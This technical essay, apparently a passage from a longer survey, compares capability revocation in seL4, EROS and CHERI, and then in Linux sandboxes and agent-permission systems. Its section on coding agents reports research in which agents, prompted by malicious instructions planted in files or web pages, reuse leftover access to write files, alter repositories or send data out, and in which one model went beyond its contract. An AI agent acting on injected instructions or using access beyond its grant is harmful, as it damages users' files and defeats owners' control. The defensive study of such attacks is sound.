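The buffer has 32 pages of 2 MiB, each with its own capability. To map a page, a process needs its own copy of that page's capability. If the tool and the helper run six processes in all, and every process maps the whole buffer, they hold 192 page capabilities. The other eight capabilities are for the channel. With 4 KiB pages, the same six processes would need 98,304.

The session has to create the pages itself, so that it holds the originals and the others hold copies. The file service mints separately badged capabilities for the session and the tool, and keeps both originals. The file service has to revoke access to the channel itself, because any capability it sends to the session in a message is a copy, which has no children to revoke.

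The session can also limit which programs receive copies. Grosvenor and Walker explain that the kernel transfers a capability in a message only if the sender's channel capability has a right called Grant. A weaker right, GrantReply, is enough for the tool to call the file service and wait for an answer. If none of the tool's channels to other programs has the Grant right, the tool cannot send copies to those programs. It can still give copies to the helper, because it built the helper and controls the helper's table of slots.

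The withdrawal then goes as follows:

1. The session revokes its capability for the first page. The kernel deletes the six copies and removes the page from all six processes. The tool and the helper still have the other 62 MiB.
2. The session does the same for the remaining 31 pages. Now only the session can reach the buffer. Revoking the untyped region that the pages came from would take a single call, but would also delete the session's own page capabilities.
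3. The session asks the file service to revoke the tool's badge, and the kernel deletes the eight copies. The tool and the helper can make no new requests. The session's badge still works.
4. The file service cancels any requests that are still in the queue with the tool's badge.

If a thread is waiting to send a capability to another program when the revoke empties that capability's slot, the kernel has nothing to transfer once the receiver is ready. But the file service can still answer a call it accepted before the revoke. When the service accepts a call, the kernel creates a reply capability that points directly to the waiting thread and doesn't depend on the channel. To prevent this, the service can decline to answer. The session can also suspend the tool's thread, if it has a capability for that thread, and the kernel then destroys the reply capability.

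Giving each tool its own pages also takes time. *CapBuddy* (Lu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that the standard memory allocator for seL4 programs was 33.4 times slower than Linux's, mainly because splitting or merging a block involves system calls and record-keeping for capabilities. The paper's allocator moves much of this work into the background and is 20 to 54.5 times faster than the standard one.

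### The tool on KeyKOS or EROS

Here the session builds the buffer as a tree. With 4 KiB pages and 16-slot nodes, 64 MiB takes 16,384 pages under four levels of nodes, 1,093 nodes in all. The session puts one more node above this tree for the tool, and the file service supplies a wrapper for the tool's requests. Both forwarding objects use storage from a small space bank that the session created for them. Each of the 200 capabilities refers to either the added node or the wrapper.

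To withdraw access, the session destroys the small bank:

1. The bank frees the node above the buffer. The kernel raises that node's allocation count and removes the page-table entries that depended on it. The tool and the helper lose all 64 MiB together but can still send requests to the file service.
2. The bank frees the wrapper's node, and the requests fail too.
3. The 200 capabilities stay where they are. The kernel empties each one if a program tries to use it.

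The session keeps its access throughout, because its own address space leads directly to the buffer's tree and it has a separate capability for the file service. The kernel's work depends on the two objects and the page-table entries, so it would be the same for two capabilities or 20,000 if the programs had mapped the same memory. An answer to an earlier request can still arrive, as in seL4, because the service replies through a resume capability, not the wrapper.

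This works only because the session set up both forwarding objects before it started the tool.

### The tool on CHERI

A CHERI capability is meaningful only within one address space. Filardo and colleagues point out that CheriBSD therefore stops programs from exchanging valid capabilities through files they both map. If the tool ran as a separate process, the session would share the buffer through page tables and could withdraw it by changing them, without a sweep. CHERI's own revocation mechanism matters only if the session, the tool and the helper are compartments of one process.

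In that case the session needs two buffers, its own and a 64 MiB duplicate for the tool, because a sweep disables all pointers to a block, including the session's. The session gives the tool access to the file service through a sealed handle, which works as a forwarding object. The 200 capabilities are now copies of this handle and pointers to the duplicate.

1. The session closes the record behind the handle. Later requests from the tool or the helper fail, whichever copy of the handle they use.
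2. The session overwrites the duplicate with zeros and frees it. The allocator puts it in quarantine and sets 4,194,304 bits in the bitmap, which take up 512 KiB. The tool and the helper can still use the memory, but the document is gone from it.
3. The session asks for a sweep. One would start soon anyway in a small program, since 64 MiB is a quarter of a 256 MiB heap.
4. After the sweep's opening pause, neither the tool nor the helper can use the duplicate.
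5. When the sweep ends, the allocator can reuse the memory.

The session could avoid the duplicate by giving the tool a second mapping of the same pages and later removing that mapping. Filardo and colleagues extended CheriBSD so that the kernel keeps the vacated addresses blocked until a sweep has removed the old pointers, but they did not measure the extra work.

*CAP-VMs* (2022) prevents compartments from storing CHERI capabilities in memory. A trusted monitor stores the capabilities for a shared buffer once, when communication begins, and destroys them when it ends. The kernel clears any that remain in registers at the next switch between programs. The owner can therefore cut off one recipient without sweeping memory. But code in these compartments cannot use CHERI capabilities as ordinary pointers, because programs have to keep pointers in memory.

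### When is forwarding cheaper than searching?

A simple model compares a record of copies, as in seL4, with a forwarding object, as in KeyKOS and EROS. Let *n* be the number of copies and *s* the cost of finding and deleting each one. Let *k* be the number of calls that go through the forwarding object before the session destroys it, and *f* the extra cost of each call. Forwarding is cheaper if

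*k* × *f* < *n* × *s*

*safeL4* (2026) reports timings for seL4 on a Raspberry Pi 3B+, a small computer with a 1.4 GHz processor. Calling a program in another address space took 249 cycles, and returning the reply took 268. A forwarding program adds one more call and reply to each request, so *f* is 517 cycles plus the cycles the program itself uses.

Nobody seems to have published a value for *s*. On the same board, seL4 took 149 cycles to enter the kernel and return, and 538 to allocate a page capability. So 500 cycles for deleting a copy is plausible, but it is only an illustration.

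With these numbers, searching for 200 copies takes 100,000 cycles, or about 71 microseconds. Forwarding takes fewer cycles up to 193 calls. A tool that fetches a 64 MiB document in 1 MiB pieces makes 64 calls, and forwarding them takes about 33,000 cycles. If it fetches 4 KiB at a time, it makes 16,384 calls, and forwarding them takes about 8.5 million cycles, or 6 milliseconds.

The break-even point, the number of calls at which the two methods take the same time, varies greatly with both *s* and *f*. The kernel that *safeL4* introduces isolates programs by requiring them to use the safe part of Rust, so a call does not have to switch address spaces, and a call and reply took 44 cycles. The table gives the break-even point for 200 copies.

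| Search cost per copy (illustrative) | Forwarding program on seL4, 517 cycles | Forwarding program on safeL4, 44 cycles |
|---|---|---|
| 100 cycles | 39 calls | 455 calls |
| 500 cycles | 193 calls | 2,273 calls |
| 2,000 cycles | 774 calls | 9,091 calls |

An EROS wrapper should also have a low *f*, because the kernel redirects the message itself, but no one has published a measurement. Once the tool has mapped the shared buffer, *f* is close to zero for that buffer, so forwarding is a good choice for memory in KeyKOS even if the tool reads the buffer millions of times.

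The model doesn't account for the work of creating the forwarding object or for when each delay occurs. Forwarding slows the tool a little on every call, while the whole search happens at the end, when the session may be waiting for it.

If the session revokes only some of its grants, *n* × *s* should be multiplied by the fraction it revokes. That fraction probably matters less for a sandbox than for a long-lived server. On seL4, the session will eventually reclaim the tool's memory, and the kernel then has to delete the tool's capabilities anyway, so revoking early mostly means doing that work sooner.

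The systems cannot be ranked from published figures, because those figures come from different machines and decades. The EROS times come from a Pentium II in 1999, the seL4 times from a much newer ARM board, and most CHERI measurements from Morello or slow prototypes. None of them measures revoking a known number of copies.

### Why the number of copies hardly matters to a CHERI sweep

The formula doesn't apply to CHERI, because a sweep has no list of copies to follow. The time it takes depends roughly on

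memory to scan ÷ scanning speed

In Filardo and colleagues' gRPC test on Morello, where the heap averaged 340 MiB, the background part of a sweep took about 86 milliseconds. If the session's process were similar, withdrawing the buffer would take about that long whether the tool had made two copies of the capability or 200. Even 200,000 copies would add only about 3 MiB to the heap, less than 1%.

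The same relationship holds on the small CHERIoT processors. At 20 MHz, the hardware scanner can check one 8-byte capability per cycle, so it takes just over 3 milliseconds to scan 512 KiB of memory.

If ten tools in the same process lose their buffers together, the session still needs only one sweep. In seL4, the kernel would have to delete each tool's copies separately.

A sweep also has a different purpose. Filardo and colleagues contrast it with hierarchical revocation, which removes one branch of a tree of grants and so requires a record of where each capability came from. They treat both seL4's tree and forwarding objects as ways to keep that record. For a memory allocator, a sweep only has to ensure that no usable pointer to a freed block remains anywhere in the process, regardless of compartment.

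### Ending access before cleaning up

A system can also combine a record of grants with a check on each access. *SADRA* (2026) does this for computers whose processors and memory are in separate units. Its controllers keep capabilities in trees. To revoke a capability, the controller in charge of the memory installs a fence that blocks every access through the revoked branch. Installing the fence takes a fixed time, however many times programs have passed the capability on. The controller removes the individual capabilities later.

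In the example, all 200 copies would stop working at the same time, and the search would no longer delay the session. But the controller has to check for a fence on every request, so each of the tool's accesses takes slightly more work from the start.

*Capstone* puts a similar tree into the processor, using the same list layout as Elkaduwe's seL4 prototype. Every capability contains the number of its entry in the tree. A revoke marks the entries in a branch as invalid without looking for the capabilities themselves. Old capabilities may still refer to those entries, so the processor cannot reuse them straight away. A clean-up is still needed, as it is for allocation counts and PICASSO's identifiers.

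### What the session has to trust

On seL4, the session relies on the kernel and ordinary hardware, including the page tables. It also relies on the file service to revoke the badge, but it already trusts that service with the files. The session's memory allocator can do less harm than one on CHERI, because the kernel will not create new objects in memory that old capabilities still cover.

On EROS, the session has to trust the kernel and the program that implements the space banks. Shapiro and colleagues reported in 1996 that the kernel was less than 64 KB of code. If the space bank program failed to free the wrapper's node, the tool would keep its access. The owner of a forwarding object can also take out the direct capability inside. If an ordinary program does the forwarding, it can read, change or drop every message, so both the tool and the file service have to trust it.

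CHERI adds the validity tags and the memory allocator to the list. If the allocator released the buffer too early, or the kernel missed a pointer during the sweep, the tool could keep a working pointer to memory that now belongs to another part of the program.

The microkernel in *safeL4* uses language-based isolation and keeps a derivation tree with several levels, so the tool could take back what it gave the helper. However, the session's security then depends on the Rust compiler, its core libraries and a kernel of 11,688 lines, 1,765 of which use unsafe Rust. Programs in C still need hardware isolation.

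Hardware can also fail or come under attack. Schreyer (2026), in *CHERI under Fault Injection*, used an emulator to flip chosen bits or skip a check. One or two precisely placed faults defeated CHERI's memory protection, including against use-after-free. CHERI's designers exclude physical attacks from their guarantees, and the emulation doesn't measure how hard these faults would be to cause in a real chip. The seL4 proofs likewise assume the hardware works correctly, so the result doesn't show that CHERI is more fragile than the other approaches.

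### The five tests

The CHERI column assumes CheriBSD with Cornucopia Reloaded and covers only memory, since the file service needs a forwarding object on all CHERI systems.

| Test | seL4 | KeyKOS and EROS | CHERI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it reach one holder only? | For channels, if each holder has its own badge. For memory, only if each holder has its own pages | Yes, if each holder has its own forwarding object | No. Each holder needs its own copy of the data or its own mapping |
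| Does it reach onward copies? | Yes, in every program's table | Yes, but not direct capabilities that the holder obtained in other ways | Yes, throughout the process |
| How soon does it take effect? | One copy at a time. Access has ended when the call returns | As soon as the kernel destroys the forwarding object and removes its page-table entries | After the opening pause of the next sweep, which the session can request |
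| Is it complete? | It covers mappings and capabilities in unsent messages. Queued requests need a separate call, and a reply may still arrive | It covers mappings. A reply may still arrive | It covers memory, registers and the kernel's records, but not addresses stored as integers |
| Who may order it? | Whoever controls the original. The tool can revoke the helper's access only if it holds an original itself | Whoever controls the forwarding object or its storage | Any part of the program that can free the buffer |

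## Can a sandbox for agent tools use these mechanisms today?

AI agents mostly run ordinary programs, such as Python scripts, compilers and package managers, which are written for systems like Linux. An owner who wants to withdraw such a tool's access therefore depends on what Linux and its sandboxes allow.

### What current sandboxes can withdraw

Four kinds of tool sandbox are common on Linux. A restricted process is an ordinary program that the kernel prevents from using certain files, network addresses or system calls. A container (such as a Docker container) also gives the program its own view of the file system and network. gVisor puts a second kernel, which runs as an ordinary program, between the tool and Linux. A small virtual machine (such as a Firecracker VM) runs the tool on a guest kernel.

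The start-up times below come from *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026), which presents a restricted-process sandbox for developers' own computers and compares it with the alternatives.

| Sandbox | Start-up time | What the owner can withdraw while the tool runs |
|---|---|---|
| Sandlock | 6 ms | Permission to open chosen files or make new connections |
| firejail and bubblewrap (restricted processes) | 30 ms | The network, if the sandbox has its own virtual network interface |
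| Firecracker | 100 ms | The network. The host supplies the disk as a block device, so it cannot easily withdraw one file |
| gVisor | 200 ms | The network |
| Docker without root privileges | 300 ms | The network, but not folders that the owner shared at the start |

These times favour Sandlock, which Wang and Zheng built, and they report measurements only for Sandlock, Docker and a program with no sandbox. According to their comparison, only Sandlock lets the owner's code change the policy in response to what the tool does.

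Sandlock puts fixed rules, such as which folders a tool may read, into the Linux kernel. Decisions that depend on the tool's behaviour go to a supervisor, a separate program that the kernel consults while it holds the tool's system call. Suppose that a tool needs the network to install packages but should not have it when it runs their tests:

1. The tool downloads and installs the packages.
2. It asks Linux to start the test program. The kernel holds this call and notifies the supervisor.
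3. The supervisor runs a function that the owner has written. The function removes network access and blocks a sensitive file.
4. The supervisor lets the test program start. If the program tries to open a new connection, the attempt fails.

The function recognises the test program by its name and arguments, which a hostile package could disguise. Wang and Zheng therefore use the name as a signal for tightening the rules and rely on the rules for containment. All ten of their checks on files, network addresses and resource limits gave the right result, but none of them involved withdrawing a permission from a running program.

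Sending network traffic through the supervisor increased the round-trip time for a 256-byte message from 20 microseconds to 55. The added delay hardly matters for a call to a language model, which takes at least a tenth of a second.

### Files and connections that are already open

Linux normally checks a program's permission for a file when the program opens it. The program then receives a file descriptor and uses it for later reads and writes, which don't repeat the check. If the owner changes the file's permissions or deletes its name, the descriptor still works. Landlock, the Linux feature that Sandlock uses for its fixed file rules, also doesn't affect files that are already open.

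Sandlock's supervisor doesn't seem to close this gap. It intercepts system calls that open a file, but not those that read or write one. A tool that opened letter.txt before the owner blocked access to the file can probably keep reading it.

Descriptors also spread like other capabilities. A program can duplicate one, pass it to a child process or send it to another program through a local socket. Linux has no equivalent of seL4's revoke. A debugger can force a program to close a descriptor, but the owner would first have to find every program that holds a copy. The program may also have mapped the file into its memory, and then it no longer needs the descriptor.

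If the owner gave the tool a separate copy of the file, the owner can truncate that copy to zero length. All open descriptors then refer to an empty file, and a program that reads a page mapped from the copy receives an error signal. This is the same remedy as giving a CHERI compartment its own copy of the data and later erasing that copy.

Connections are easier to end because their traffic passes through the host. The owner can block a container's or virtual machine's traffic from outside, including on connections that are already open. For a restricted process, Sandlock's supervisor already duplicates the tool's sockets into itself to open connections on the tool's behalf. Shutting down a duplicate would end the connection for every program that holds the socket, although Wang and Zheng don't describe this use.

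If a tool has opened a file directly and the owner needs to keep that file intact, killing the tool is the only sure way to end its access. The owner must also kill every other process that may have received the file descriptor. A container or virtual machine makes this easier, because ending it ends every process inside. But a process outside the sandbox that has received a copy of the descriptor keeps its access.

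The owner can avoid the problem by never giving the tool a direct descriptor. A file service can open the file and check each request, like the forwarding objects in EROS. Linux can present such a service as a normal folder, so tools don't have to change. The service can then refuse later reads, but not reads of data the kernel has already cached.

### Lingering authority in coding agents

Ending a tool doesn't remove the agent's permission to start another one with the same access. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) studies this problem in coding agents, which are language models that edit and test software. These agents often receive broad access for a whole task, even though they need some files for only one step. If an agent later reads a file or web page with malicious instructions, it may use the leftover access to follow them.

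Santos-Grueiro's remedy is PORTICO, a monitor between the model and its tools. Somebody first writes a contract for the task. It lists what the agent may use from the start, what it may request later, which events end each grant and what is always forbidden. In the paper's main example, the agent has to add a timeout setting to a program:

1. The agent starts with access to the file src/api.py, its tests and the command that runs them.
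2. It tries to read some notes on packaging. The contract forbids this, so PORTICO refuses.
3. It asks for access to src/serialization.py, which the contract allows on request. PORTICO creates a handle for the file and includes it in the options that the model sees on its next turn.
4. The agent reads and edits the file through the handle.
5. The tests pass. PORTICO closes the grant and removes the handle from the model's options.
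6. If the agent tries the old handle again, PORTICO refuses before anything happens to the file.

A grant ends only on an event that PORTICO can trust, such as the result of a test PORTICO started or an instruction from an authenticated person. The grant doesn't change if the model writes that it has finished, and the model can't reopen a closed grant by asking.

PORTICO checks each handle against its own record of open grants, much as the EROS kernel compares a capability's count with the object's. To revoke a grant, it doesn't have to find copies of the handle, which may still be in the model's conversation.

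The main experiment ran the model Qwen3-Coder 30B on 68 prepared tasks, five times each under each arrangement. Seventeen tasks put forbidden resources within the agent's reach, 37 tested ordinary coding work, much of which needed extra access, and 14 placed a legitimate task among hostile or irrelevant material.

| Result | Full access | Fixed list of permissions | Coarse sandbox | PORTICO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
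| Violation rate with forbidden resources in reach | 100% | 82% | 86% | 0% |
| Ordinary coding tasks completed | 97% | 97% | 97% | 87% |
| Violation rate with hostile or irrelevant material | 31% | 30% | 30% | 0% |

A version of PORTICO without later grants also had no violations, but it completed only 21% of the ordinary coding tasks. Temporary grants therefore recovered most of the lost work. The same contract determined both what PORTICO blocked and what the scorer counted as a violation, so the absence of violations shows that PORTICO enforced its contracts but doesn't show whether people will write good ones.

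To isolate the effect of revocation, Santos-Grueiro compared PORTICO with a version that made the same grants at the same times but never closed them. Both versions finished the task and stayed within the contract in all ten runs. When the agent tried to read a file again after its grant should have ended, PORTICO blocked the read all ten times, while the other version allowed it every time.

Further tests covered attempts to cause damage through old handles. In six cases, a live model used a handle properly once and then received a malicious instruction to reuse it to write files, alter a Git repository or send data over the network. PORTICO blocked all six attempts, while the version without revocation carried out all six. Two sets of six scripted cases gave the same result.

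This split follows almost directly from the design, since the second version lacked only the ability to close grants. The tests confirm that PORTICO's revocation works on the paths they covered. They don't measure how often an agent would misuse leftover access without being told to, and Santos-Grueiro doesn't claim they do.

Refusing closed handles seems to matter more than hiding them from the model. Another version of PORTICO showed the model a broad range of possible actions but checked them just as strictly. Like PORTICO, it prevented every forbidden effect in 20 runs, although it blocked 84 attempts compared with PORTICO's 67. In a separate test with eight tasks, PORTICO blocked more attempts, 48 compared with 39.

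Revocation also stopped some legitimate work. In supplementary tests on real software projects, PORTICO succeeded in 31 of 42 combinations of task and model, while the version that never revoked succeeded in all 42. The failures occurred when a contract closed a grant too early, gave no trusted way to reopen it, or relied on a new request that the model didn't make. In the main test on real projects, every arrangement completed all 14 tasks without a violation, so this result shows compatibility but no gain in safety.

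A check with GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.8 covered only three tasks. GPT-5.5 went outside the contract in two of them when it had full access, but no model did so under PORTICO.

PORTICO handled one request at a time in these experiments. If an agent makes several requests at once, the monitor has to check the handle again immediately before each effect. Otherwise, an operation it approved earlier may still go ahead after the grant has closed. The monitor cannot control commands that bypass it, so it still needs a sandbox underneath.

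### Agent libOS and AgenticOS

*Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) also enforces permissions above the operating system, in a Python runtime for agents that run for long periods, create their own tools and start child agents. Each capability records a resource, the permitted operations and the capability it came from. It can also have an expiry date or a limited number of uses. The runtime checks the capability where the operation reaches the resource, and again just before passing a request to an outside service.

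Agent libOS can save an agent's state and later start a copy from it. The saved state may include capabilities that the owner has since revoked, so when Agent libOS starts the copy, it compares the saved capabilities with the current ones and removes the revoked ones.

In 33 scripted tasks, the full runtime carried out all 119 permitted effects and no unauthorised ones. A simple wrapper around the tools let through 20 unauthorised effects on the same tasks. When Zhang removed the rule that limits what a copied agent inherits, one unauthorised effect got through. Twelve runs with a real model, on work such as repairing software and processing a refund, also met the safety and usefulness criteria. None of these tests gives a separate result for revocation.

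Agent libOS doesn't replace a sandbox. If the owner lets an agent use the command line, a program the agent starts there can act with all the rights of the user's account. Zhang recommends containers or small virtual machines where stronger isolation is needed.

*AgenticOS* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes an operating system in which agents never receive files, sockets or passwords. An agent can only request named operations, such as fetching a document from an approved address. A system service called the Logic Shutter issues and revokes the tokens for these operations, and a gateway carries them out. The small kernel underneath provides isolation and scheduling but doesn't manage the tokens.

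This arrangement would avoid the problem with open descriptors, because the gateway holds the connections itself. But AgenticOS is only a concept, with no reported prototype or tests. Zhao and colleagues don't explain what the gateway would do with an operation already under way when somebody revokes its token. They also accept that ordinary Linux software would need changes to run in the agent's environment.

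PORTICO, Agent libOS and AgenticOS check a request against a central record before carrying it out. This check is more like a forwarding object than a search for copies. An owner can build such a check on Linux.

### Are seL4, EROS and CHERI ready for this work?

None of these four agent systems is built on seL4, EROS or CHERI. Zhao and colleagues mention seL4 as a model for their kernel and CHERI as one possible way to isolate agents, but don't commit to either.

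The seL4 kernel supplies no files, network protocols or Linux system calls, so the practical way to run an unmodified tool is inside a Linux virtual machine. seL4 can revoke the virtual machine's memory or its channel to a file service. Linux still controls which of its processes can use them, so the owner would need a separate virtual machine for each tool they may want to cut off.

An agent also starts tools unpredictably, whereas many seL4 systems fix their set of programs at build time. The kernel lets a supervisor create virtual machines and reclaim their memory at runtime, but somebody has to write that supervisor, and the kernel's proofs don't cover it.

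EROS is even less useful for an ordinary tool. It has two successors, but Coyotos was never finished, and CapROS is not an established platform for Linux programs.

The main obstacle to using CHERI is hardware. Morello is a research prototype, so a team can experiment on it but cannot plan a commercial service around it. CHERIoT is for small embedded devices, which have far too little memory for a typical coding tool. The CHERI extension for RISC-V is still in preparation. Even with suitable processors, an owner would need forwarding objects for files and network connections.

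### What a completed revoke leaves behind

Revoking an agent's access to letter.txt doesn't remove text it has already read from the model's conversation, a limit Santos-Grueiro states explicitly. The agent can no longer read later versions of the file, but it can repeat what it has seen or send it through any channel that remains open. To protect the contents, the owner has to restrict where the agent can send data.

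Sandlock can do this by splitting a task into stages. One stage reads the private file but has no network access, and passes its output to a second stage that cannot open the file. This stops the second stage from getting more of the file than it is passed, but it doesn't check whether the output contains private information.

Agent libOS labels data and checks the labels before sending the data to a recipient. An agent could then read a confidential file but not send its contents to an unapproved service. Once an approved recipient has the data, Agent libOS cannot control what happens to it.

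Revoking a tool's access also doesn't cancel requests it has already sent. If the tool has asked a remote service to send a payment, the payment may still go through. If the connection fails before the service answers, the owner may not know whether it did.

Zhang handles this by recording each operation before sending it. If the runtime crashes before the request leaves, it can release the reserved permission. If the request may have left, the runtime marks the outcome as unknown, counts the permission as used and doesn't send the request again automatically. The owner still has to check with the remote service to find out what happened. A test with crashes at six points in this procedure gave the expected result each time.

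Passwords and access tokens are harder to withdraw, because whoever has read one can use it from another computer. The owner has to change the password, or ask the service to cancel the token and end any sessions the agent opened with it. Revoking the agent's access to the file that held the password doesn't stop the agent from using a password it has already read.

The better approach is to keep passwords away from the agent. In Agent libOS, the owner configures the credentials for registered services, and the agent only chooses a service by name. The gateway in AgenticOS would work the same way. The owner can then revoke the agent's local permission without changing the password, as long as the service doesn't return a new token that the agent can read.

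An owner can reverse some of a tool's effects by preparing for them in advance. Sandlock can redirect the tool's file changes to a separate layer and leave the original files unchanged. When the tool finishes, the owner can apply the changes, discard them or keep them for inspection. An owner who has lost trust in a tool can thus both end its access and undo its edits.

This doesn't work for an email or a payment. Wang and Zheng suggest holding outgoing web requests until the owner accepts the tool's work, but have not built this. It would suit requests that need no response, but a tool that needs a response before it can continue would have to wait.

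Agent libOS keeps a record of outside effects but doesn't reverse them, even if the owner restores the agent to an earlier state. To undo a payment, somebody has to request a refund, which is a new operation that needs its own permission.

### Are disposable sandboxes enough?

If each tool runs only briefly, an owner may not need to track copies of capabilities, set up forwarding objects or sweep memory. Sandlock adds about 5 milliseconds to a program's start, so the owner could give every command a new sandbox with only the access it needs. When the command ends, Linux closes its files and frees its memory.

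This works well for many command-line tools. If a document converter runs for two seconds, the owner has little time to lose trust in it, and killing it loses little work. The package example also becomes simpler, because the owner can install the packages in one sandbox and run the tests in another that never has network access.

But the agent usually keeps running after its tools exit. Santos-Grueiro's agents performed separate reads and writes, and the leftover permission belonged to the agent's session. A new sandbox for each command would not have helped if the session had given every sandbox the same permissions. The owner also has to withdraw the permission from the session, which requires only a change to the monitor's record, not a special kernel.

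Disposable sandboxes work less well for tools that keep valuable state. A browser may be logged in to several sites, a database may have loaded a large file, and a tool server may be working for several agents at once. Killing any of these to withdraw one permission would interrupt other work. Wang and Zheng suggest that a long-running server start a separate confined process for each request. This reduces the problem but doesn't help where requests have to share state in memory.

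For files and remote services, a long-lived server can check every request, so Linux is sufficient if the server is trustworthy. The case for the older capability systems is stronger with shared memory. An owner on KeyKOS or a suitable supervisor on seL4 can take a shared page away from one process without its cooperation while the others keep it, but Linux has no ordinary system call for this.
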